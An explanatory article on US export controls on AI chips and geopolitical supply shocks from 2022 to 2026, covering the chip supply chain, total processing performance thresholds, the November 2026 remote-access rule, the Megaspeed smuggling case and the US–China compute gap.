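# Semiconductor Export Controls, Geopolitical Supply Shocks and Access to AI Compute

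## How AI chips are made and how controls and shocks reach them

Semiconductor export controls require exporters to get government permission before sending advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States has applied them to artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2022, mainly to keep the most capable chips out of China. Over the same period, wars and trade disputes have cut supplies of the gases, metals, energy and finished parts that chipmakers and data centres need. Both the controls and these supply shocks affect who can get AI compute, the processing capacity that organisations own or rent to train and run AI models.

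Controls and disruptions act on the same supply chain, and a few companies in a few countries dominate most of its steps. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments regulate AI through its hardware: they can detect large computing sites, measure computing power, and exclude chosen buyers from advanced chips. Exclusion depends on concentration, because a buyer turned away by one government would otherwise go to a seller in another country. Concentration also means that the failure of one factory or gas plant can leave every buyer short of chips, including buyers in the country that wrote the controls.

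### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use design software from a handful of suppliers, the largest of which are the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China also design accelerators, and Nvidia no longer leads on some measures. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD's best chip of 2025 had 1.12 times the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's. They doubt that such margins will persuade many buyers to switch, partly because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is more widely supported than its rivals.

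Manufacturing chips requires machines that very few companies can build. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which project the finest circuit patterns onto a wafer. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. Controls therefore cover machines as well as chips, and Ansari cites ASML's EUV systems as the notable example.

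A foundry manufactures chips designed by others, and TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for Nvidia's leading accelerators. Nvidia (2022) describes the H100's processor as a die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors, which TSMC makes on a process customised for Nvidia. The die is nearly as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once. To get round this limit, Nvidia began joining dies together in its Blackwell generation of 2024. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States compete with TSMC but have won far less of this business. SMIC, China's largest foundry, works without EUV machines. A wafer spends months in the factory, so a stoppage there reaches customers long after it begins.

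The processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked and wired for speed. The main version of the H100 has five stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. Memory has become a tighter constraint with each generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

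Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory dies into one accelerator. For the H100, TSMC places the dies side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Taiwan has most of the world's capacity for this step, and a shortage of that capacity can leave finished processors and memory in storage.

Server makers such as Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron and the United States' Dell and Supermicro install the accelerators in servers, commonly eight to each. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts and a data centre with 100,000 of them needs up to 70 megawatts to run them, excluding cooling. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are among the largest buyers, and all but Meta rent much of their capacity to others.

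Electricity is the last requirement, and its limits are mostly local. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5 per cent of world consumption. The load is spread unevenly, and in Ireland data centres accounted for 22 per cent of national demand that year. A country can have enough power in total and still lack the substations and lines to deliver it to a given site.

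Several inputs cost little compared with an accelerator, but a shortage of any one of them can stop its production or use. Four of these inputs recur in the events of 2022 to 2026.

| Input | What it does | Where it comes from | Can users store it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print all but the finest layers | By-product of separating air at large steelworks; Ukraine purified much of the supply before 2022 | Yes, in cylinders |
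| Helium | Cools wafers during processing; purges equipment and reveals leaks | By-product of natural gas, with the United States and Qatar the largest producers | For a limited time, because liquid helium boils away |
| Gallium | Goes into power-conversion chips and into lasers for optical links | By-product of refining alumina, nearly all of it in China | Yes, as metal |
| Electricity | Runs chip factories and data centres | Local grids and the fuel behind them | Barely: batteries and generators cover hours or days |

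Neon, helium and gallium are by-products of steelmaking, natural gas extraction and alumina refining, respectively. They bring in so little of their producers' income that a higher price will not lead a steelworks, gas field or refinery to raise its main output. High prices can pay for new equipment to capture or purify the by-product, but that takes months or years. In the first weeks of a disruption, buyers mostly depend on stocks and other producers' spare supply.

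### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on chips. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) lists five questions for the exporter: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The last question covers conduct such as contracting, financing or freight forwarding in support of weapons proliferation, and it matters less for chips than the other four.

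To classify an item, an exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which sets performance limits. Items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates but has not listed are classified as EAR99, and BIS says they need no licence in most situations.

The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries or, for some entries, against countries named in the entry itself. In the October 2023 version, entry 3A090 required a licence for exports to three groups of countries, except those also in either of two groups of close US partners. One of the three is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

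Goods that pass the first two questions can still be restricted because of their end user or end use. The Entity List names organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, restrictions on users and uses generally apply to everything under its jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods. An ordinary component that could go freely to one Chinese factory may therefore need a licence to go to another, or to be used in a supercomputer.

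The H100 is made in Taiwan, but US export controls can still reach it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In an earlier version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a direct product as "the immediate product" of using a technology or software. The rule also covers a foreign-made chip if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself a direct product of specified US technology. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing machines, whether an American or a foreign company built it. Advanced factories everywhere use such equipment, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule.

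A chip is covered only if it also meets a condition on the buyer or the destination. Under the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the advanced computing rule applies when the exporter has knowledge that the chip is going to one of the listed country groups. It also applies anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. Certain firms on the Entity List, whose entries BIS marks with a footnote, face a broader rule. It covers foreign-made goods of any performance level if specified US technology or equipment was used to make them.

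When an export requires a licence, the agency decides whether to grant one according to its licence review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the application unless the applicant can show grounds for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without that presumption. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because they do not bother to file applications they consider hopeless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the agency expected this change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year. A government can therefore loosen or tighten trade considerably without changing the list of controlled items.

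Regulators also have difficulty knowing what happens to chips after they are sold. Ansari points out that chip controls depend on someone being able to verify the end user, spot diversion through third countries and stop barred parties from renting equivalent capacity, but do not provide the means to do any of this. In practice, BIS has to rely on companies to do it. The January 2026 policy, for instance, requires the receiving data centre to screen its customers for unauthorised remote access.

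### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A control on "advanced" chips needs a number. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the industry counts it as two operations, which explains the 2. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work in different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

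If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The score must be based on the chip's speed for dense arithmetic, but manufacturers' data sheets often quote the speed with sparsity switched on. Sparsity is a feature that lets many accelerators skip part of the work when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second in 8-bit floating point. That is the sparse figure, and Nvidia states that sparsity doubles the performance of these operations, so the dense figure is half, 1,979. The factor of 2 is already in it. Then

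TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 3.3 times the threshold. The 16-bit format gives the same result, since half the speed at twice the length cancels out. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, the listed 67 trillion operations would give only 4,288, and the chip would slip under. The highest-score convention keeps it in.

BIS pairs TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. For the H100 that is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. The 2023 rule used density to cover smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, which a buyer might otherwise have bought in larger numbers to compensate for their lower performance.

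TPP is a theoretical peak and ignores memory, so two chips with equal scores can perform quite differently in real work. BIS partly acknowledged this in its January 2026 policy, which sets a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

### Fewer buyers or fewer chips

Suppose the world makes 100 accelerators and five buyers take 20 each. A control that bars one buyer leaves 100 for the other four, who can have 25 each, perhaps at a lower price. If a fire or blockade instead cuts supply by a fifth, 80 remain for all five buyers. The shock does not determine how those 80 are divided. Each buyer could get 16, or four could get their usual 20 and the fifth none.

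That further question is allocation, or how a scarce good is divided among buyers. This can depend on price, existing contracts, the supplier's choice or the government. A government priority order, for example, obliges a supplier to fill one buyer's order before others. Suppliers may also have an interest in the outcome. Marciniak observes that a company which owns a large cloud platform can reserve scarce processors, while smaller developers depend on what it rents out. Sometimes supply goes to whoever applied first. This happened with electricity connections in West London, where data centres had helped to fill up the network, and from 2022 some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 to be connected.

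The distinction between a control and a shock is clearest over months, because over years a control can also shrink total supply. Equipment controls limit supply in the country they target, since factories that cannot buy machines cannot expand. Companies also told BIS that American firms put revenue from China back into research, so lost sales today could mean weaker products later. A single act can also be both a control and a shock. When China requires licences for gallium exports, it imposes a control, and a foreign factory that loses its deliveries as a result suffers a supply shock.

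### How long a stock lasts

A disruption does not reduce output on the day it begins if users hold a buffer, a stock of the input that they can draw on. The arithmetic is short. Let a stock cover D days of normal use. A disruption removes a share s of normal supply, and other sources replace a share r. Each day the user then draws s − r of a normal day's use from the stock, which therefore lasts

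D / (s − r) days.

If r is as large as s, nothing comes out of the stock and it lasts indefinitely.

A hypothetical factory holds 60 days' worth of a process gas. It loses 40 per cent of its normal supply and finds replacements for 15 per cent of that normal supply, so the stock lasts 60 / (0.40 − 0.15) = 240 days. With no replacement it would last 150 days, and with 25 per cent it would last 400. Each extra point of replacement adds more days than the last, so even a modest new supplier can make the stock last much longer. If the 15 per cent replacement arrives only after 60 days, the factory has already used 24 days' worth of stock. The remaining 36 days' worth lasts another 144 days, for a total of 204.

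Once the stock is gone, the factory still receives 75 per cent of its usual gas, so it can keep running at about three quarters of normal output if output is proportional to gas use.

The formula leaves out a lot. Some inputs can barely be stored. For grid electricity, D is close to zero, and a data centre that loses grid power stops as soon as its batteries and generators run down. For liquid helium, D shrinks even when nobody uses the stock, because some of it evaporates. Chip factories also need much purer gases than welders or balloon sellers do, and engineers must test a new supplier's gas before using it on wafers. Gas that fails those tests adds nothing to r.

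Hoarding is harder to account for. Buyers who fear a shortage order more than they use, so the market runs out before physical supply has fallen very far, and a cautious firm that raises its own D lowers its neighbour's r. National averages don't show how unevenly stock is distributed. A country with 60 days in stock may contain one factory with 110 days and another with 10, and the second will run short within weeks unless the first shares.

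### How controls and shocks can affect one another

An export control can provoke a supply shock, most obviously when the target retaliates by restricting something whose supply it dominates. Companies raised this possibility early. One public comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in 2023 warned that the October 2022 controls could "boomerang" if China replied in kind, and the agency responded that such concerns "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because a government that dominates the supply of a mineral may have its own reasons to ration it. The evidence is stronger if that government names the control as its reason, or lifts its restriction when the control eases.

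Supply shocks can also change controls. A chip shortage at home gives a government a reason to withhold chips from foreign buyers, while dependence on a foreign supplier gives it a reason to relax its controls. Evidence of this influence would be a new rule, a suspension or a licence condition that refers to supply. The January 2026 policy already includes such a condition, requiring exporters to China to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. If a shortage lengthened those customers' waiting times, fewer exporters could truthfully certify this, and exports would fall even if BIS left the rule unchanged.

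A control can also block a substitute during a shock. A buyer has lost one supplier and another has the goods, but the law forbids the sale or delays it until it is too late to help. In the buffer formula, the control keeps r below what the market could physically provide. This is hard to prove because it requires evidence of a specific buyer, a replacement that was actually available and of the right quality, and a licence that officials refused or delayed, or that no one thought worth requesting.

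Finally, a shock can weaken or strengthen a control's effect even if the rule doesn't change. Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the effect of US controls by comparing the TPP of the best chip available with and without them. Because this ratio compares individual chips, it misses most of the effect of a shock, which mainly changes how many chips each side can get. Losing Taiwan's packaging capacity would narrow the American lead, because it would hurt American buyers more than Chinese buyers already barred from the best accelerators. A cut in Chinese foundries' imports of a gas that their foreign rivals get elsewhere would widen the lead, because the Chinese foundries make the chips meant to replace those China cannot buy.

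## United States controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised its AI chip controls repeatedly since it introduced them on 7 October 2022. Several revisions blocked ways around the rules that buyers or suppliers had found: redesigning chips to score below the limit, shipping them through third countries, or renting data centres abroad. The stated purpose has changed little. In its October 2023 rule, BIS called the controls critical to limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance technology, including through AI. It also said it did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and much of the back-and-forth since then has concerned that second aim.

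### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two conditions. Its computing score, calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered for training large models, when thousands of accelerators constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

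Nvidia could therefore return to the Chinese market by slowing the links between its chips. It sold the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 slowed in the same way. For AI work, their processors were as fast as those in the originals. Customers lost speed mainly when they spread one job over many chips, and skilled engineers could recover some of that loss.

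In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed condition with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Data-centre chips needed a licence if they had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through intermediaries.

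Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. Both figures are just below the lower tier's thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
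| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was more useful than its TPP suggests because TPP does not measure memory performance. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and a chip generating text from a trained model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

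The year between the two rules also gave Chinese companies time to buy chips. Some built up huge stockpiles while others turned to smugglers, according to *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025), a New York Times report carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Stockpiled accelerators are a much better buffer than stockpiled gas, because using a chip does not consume it. A company that bought H800s in 2023 could still be training models on them in 2026, so a control takes time to affect China's total compute.

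### Control by letter

BIS can also restrict exports without changing its thresholds. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export that BIS considers an unacceptable risk. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. A competitor can keep selling a similar product until it receives its own letter. The public often learns of these letters only when a listed company has to warn its shareholders.

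In August 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China. In April 2025 the government used the same power to restrict the H20. Nvidia told investors that the new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which is measured by total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it had planned to sell in China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China had accounted for $17 billion of the company's $130 billion in revenue the year before.

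The size of that charge suggests that barring one buyer does not always leave more chips for the rest. Nvidia had built the H20 only for the Chinese market, and customers who could buy an H100 had little reason to want one. The control freed some factory capacity for later orders, but it did not add the existing H20s to the supply for other buyers.

Within three months, the administration reversed itself and became willing to grant licences, though it kept the licence requirement. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that officials had promised it licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. But by then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from ordering it. In January 2026 BIS also made licences possible for the more powerful H200.

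In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, forcing the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

By 2025 a Chinese company could avoid the chip thresholds by renting computing power instead of buying chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of American cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said much of this new capacity was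 for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

The Biden administration responded in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for destinations and buyers that BIS trusted. Eighteen close partners formed a first tier. For many other countries, BIS limited how many chips certain approved data-centre operators could receive, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

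Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and US allies. BIS instead issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere risked breaking US rules, and that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies should raise suspicion of military use. The guidance did not clearly ban renting computing power to these companies, but it left the legality uncertain.

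Since November 2023, sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had required a licence. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing provision. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that provision, it inadvertently led some exporters to ask whether the restriction on subsidiaries had lapsed too. The BIS *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the restriction remained in force, but allowed legitimate data centres to keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

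### What the November 2026 rule covers

Until 2026, renting out computing power had fairly firm legal protection. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this protection to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power was outside its export regulations. The provider ships nothing to the customer, so there is no export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent an H100 in Johor, Malaysia, even though it could not buy the chip in China.

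The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, places conditions on the hardware rather than on renting out access to it. An exporter needs a licence if it has knowledge that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide a significant volume of compute to companies based in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The rule also covers compute provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

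"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the calculation is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which comes from rounding each chip's performance score to 16,000. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, which is tiny compared with Malaysia's three gigawatts.

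A company just below the threshold could still train a respectable model by 2024 standards, but the largest models of 2026 would be far out of reach. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that the full training of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, which would take about 153 days on 757 such chips. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have treated exports of more than twice as much computing power as small orders that needed no licence.

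BIS adds up a customer's capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the customer's chips between them. Sites with no such link are counted separately, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s in each of several places. It could use them to answer users' questions, but would find it hard to combine them for one training run without creating a link that makes BIS count them together.

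Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese developer. Those 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the developer rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The National Law Review (2026) notes that this applies to whoever makes the transfer, even if someone else imported the chips.

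The controls also cover indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre serves, for example, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This shifts the work of finding Chinese customers from BIS to the companies that sell and house the chips.

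Operators already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a licence would lift, so an operator cannot easily tell what law it would break by continuing without one. The practical threat is clearer, because a data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips will soon struggle to compete. The rule also lets BIS send is-informed letters for this use, so it can require a single supplier to obtain a licence before the threshold question is settled.

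One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user. A Chinese shopping site can rent 5,000 H100s in Jakarta to decide which shoes to show, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, so the site cannot also use the chips to write product descriptions. BIS reasons that recommendation poses less of a security threat. But the same chips can run both kinds of work, and a regulator in Washington will find it hard to tell which they are running.

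A separate requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Sellers need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. Sellers using this exception must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exception makes it easier for Google to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian competitor. The United Arab Emirates has a different arrangement, which exempts approved companies.

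A Chinese company can try to obtain accelerators by designing its own and paying a foreign foundry to make them, possibly through a front company. In 2024 analysts found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats certain advanced chips as restricted data-centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise.

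Since November 2026, a foundry has needed a licence to ship such a chip to any destination unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries can qualify. Holland & Knight warns that companies based in Israel cannot, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The rule also removes some of the ways a foundry could rebut the presumption for designers with ties to China, other countries of concern or the five newly controlled countries.

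BIS issued all this without a new law. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it express power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale reads the agency's earlier support for the bill as a sign that it once thought it needed that power. BIS's legal position may be stronger than this suggests, since it plainly can regulate the export of a chip and set conditions on its later use. Its authority is most doubtful where a foreign operator changes only its customers.

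BIS also claims that part of the ban has applied since 2023, when its rules began restricting exports "for an entity" based in China. It now says the phrase always covered Chinese companies that rented more than half of a data centre's compute. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive prohibition, and the 2009 opinion gives operators a reasonable defence. Even so, BIS has advised companies in breach to report themselves.

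The Bureau of Industry and Security signed the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

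Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred the total from incomplete evidence because the participants hide the trade. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of China's compute.

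Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why even a single case is hard to settle. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. The Associated Press reported that its assets then grew about 90-fold in a year to almost $3 billion, and that its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million in 2024. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* cites a New York Times finding that the company spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy about 67,000 accelerators, nearly 90 times the new rental threshold.

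Megaspeed is alleged to have sent some of these chips to China or let Chinese companies use them where they were. Shipping them to China without a licence was illegal, but renting them out appeared lawful until November 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The company has denied that any chips were illicitly moved, and nobody has published proof of how many, if any, entered China.

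According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a Megaspeed site that June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. Singapore ran its own investigation and found insufficient evidence of a crime by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). The case became front-page news only in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, on 23 November, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

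That week BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. It did not claim that diversion had occurred. One of the seven is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips and plans to fight the listing.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that listing Megaspeed would achieve almost nothing because BIS had left out the footnote that extends an entry to foreign-made goods, such as most of Nvidia's accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. By this account, Megaspeed's applications for such chips now face a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review. The reply is convincing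 for the most advanced chips, but Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made ones.

### How much compute China has, and what it does with it

The size of China's data centres is the clearest sign that the country is short of compute. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

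Epoch AI compared two sites, so its figure is weak evidence about national totals. China could have many medium-sized data centres, and its companies also use computing capacity abroad. Concentrating compute at one site still matters for the most demanding training runs, which work best on one large, tightly connected cluster.

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by renting chips. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). It therefore does not expect domestic chips to quickly replace the ones it rents. Moonshot might be exaggerating the damage to get the rule softened, or understating it to reassure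 investors.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, with open-weight models six to seven months behind.

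These lags probably understate the distance to the frontier, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Tuning a model for benchmarks may also inflate its scores. But even if the lags were twice as long, they would be far shorter than a comparison of the largest data centres would suggest.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its own chip industry?

Supporters of the controls argue that if Chinese companies could buy the chips they wanted, they would not need to smuggle them or rent them in Malaysia, where access depends on foreign regulators. With fewer accelerators, these companies must run fewer experiments, do smaller training runs or serve fewer users. A lag of a few months could also be valuable because models are improving so quickly.

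Critics of the controls point out that after four years a Chinese company sells a model that is only three months behind, and that the shortage has given its engineers a strong reason to use less compute. But Kimi and its rivals were developed with American chips, obtained through stockpiles of H800s, licensed or smuggled purchases, and rented clusters. The small lag is therefore weak evidence of what effective controls would do, and somewhat better evidence that the controls up to November 2026 leaked.

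But if leaks explain why China has kept up, as supporters of the controls argue, they also limit how much the controls can have slowed it so far. And if Chinese developers get more out of each chip, a given cut in supply slows them less than a count of accelerators would suggest.

The substitution argument is more serious because it concerns the long run. A ban on Nvidia gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia's better chips, and their orders pay for Huawei's next design. Their programmers also have to adapt to Huawei's software, which weakens Nvidia's advantage in CUDA. This shift has begun. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier to move to a new chip than training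 one, but it accounts for much of the demand.

One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have subsidised it anyway. The H20 case supports this, because Chinese officials steered companies away from the chip when Washington allowed sales again in 2025, so American permission alone did not stop substitution. The loss of Chinese sales had not left Nvidia short of money for research by then either, since its worldwide revenue grew by 114 per cent in the year before the April letter. Still, government policy has limited effect if the domestic product is much worse. An export control removes the better alternative for every buyer, including those who would have ignored official advice.

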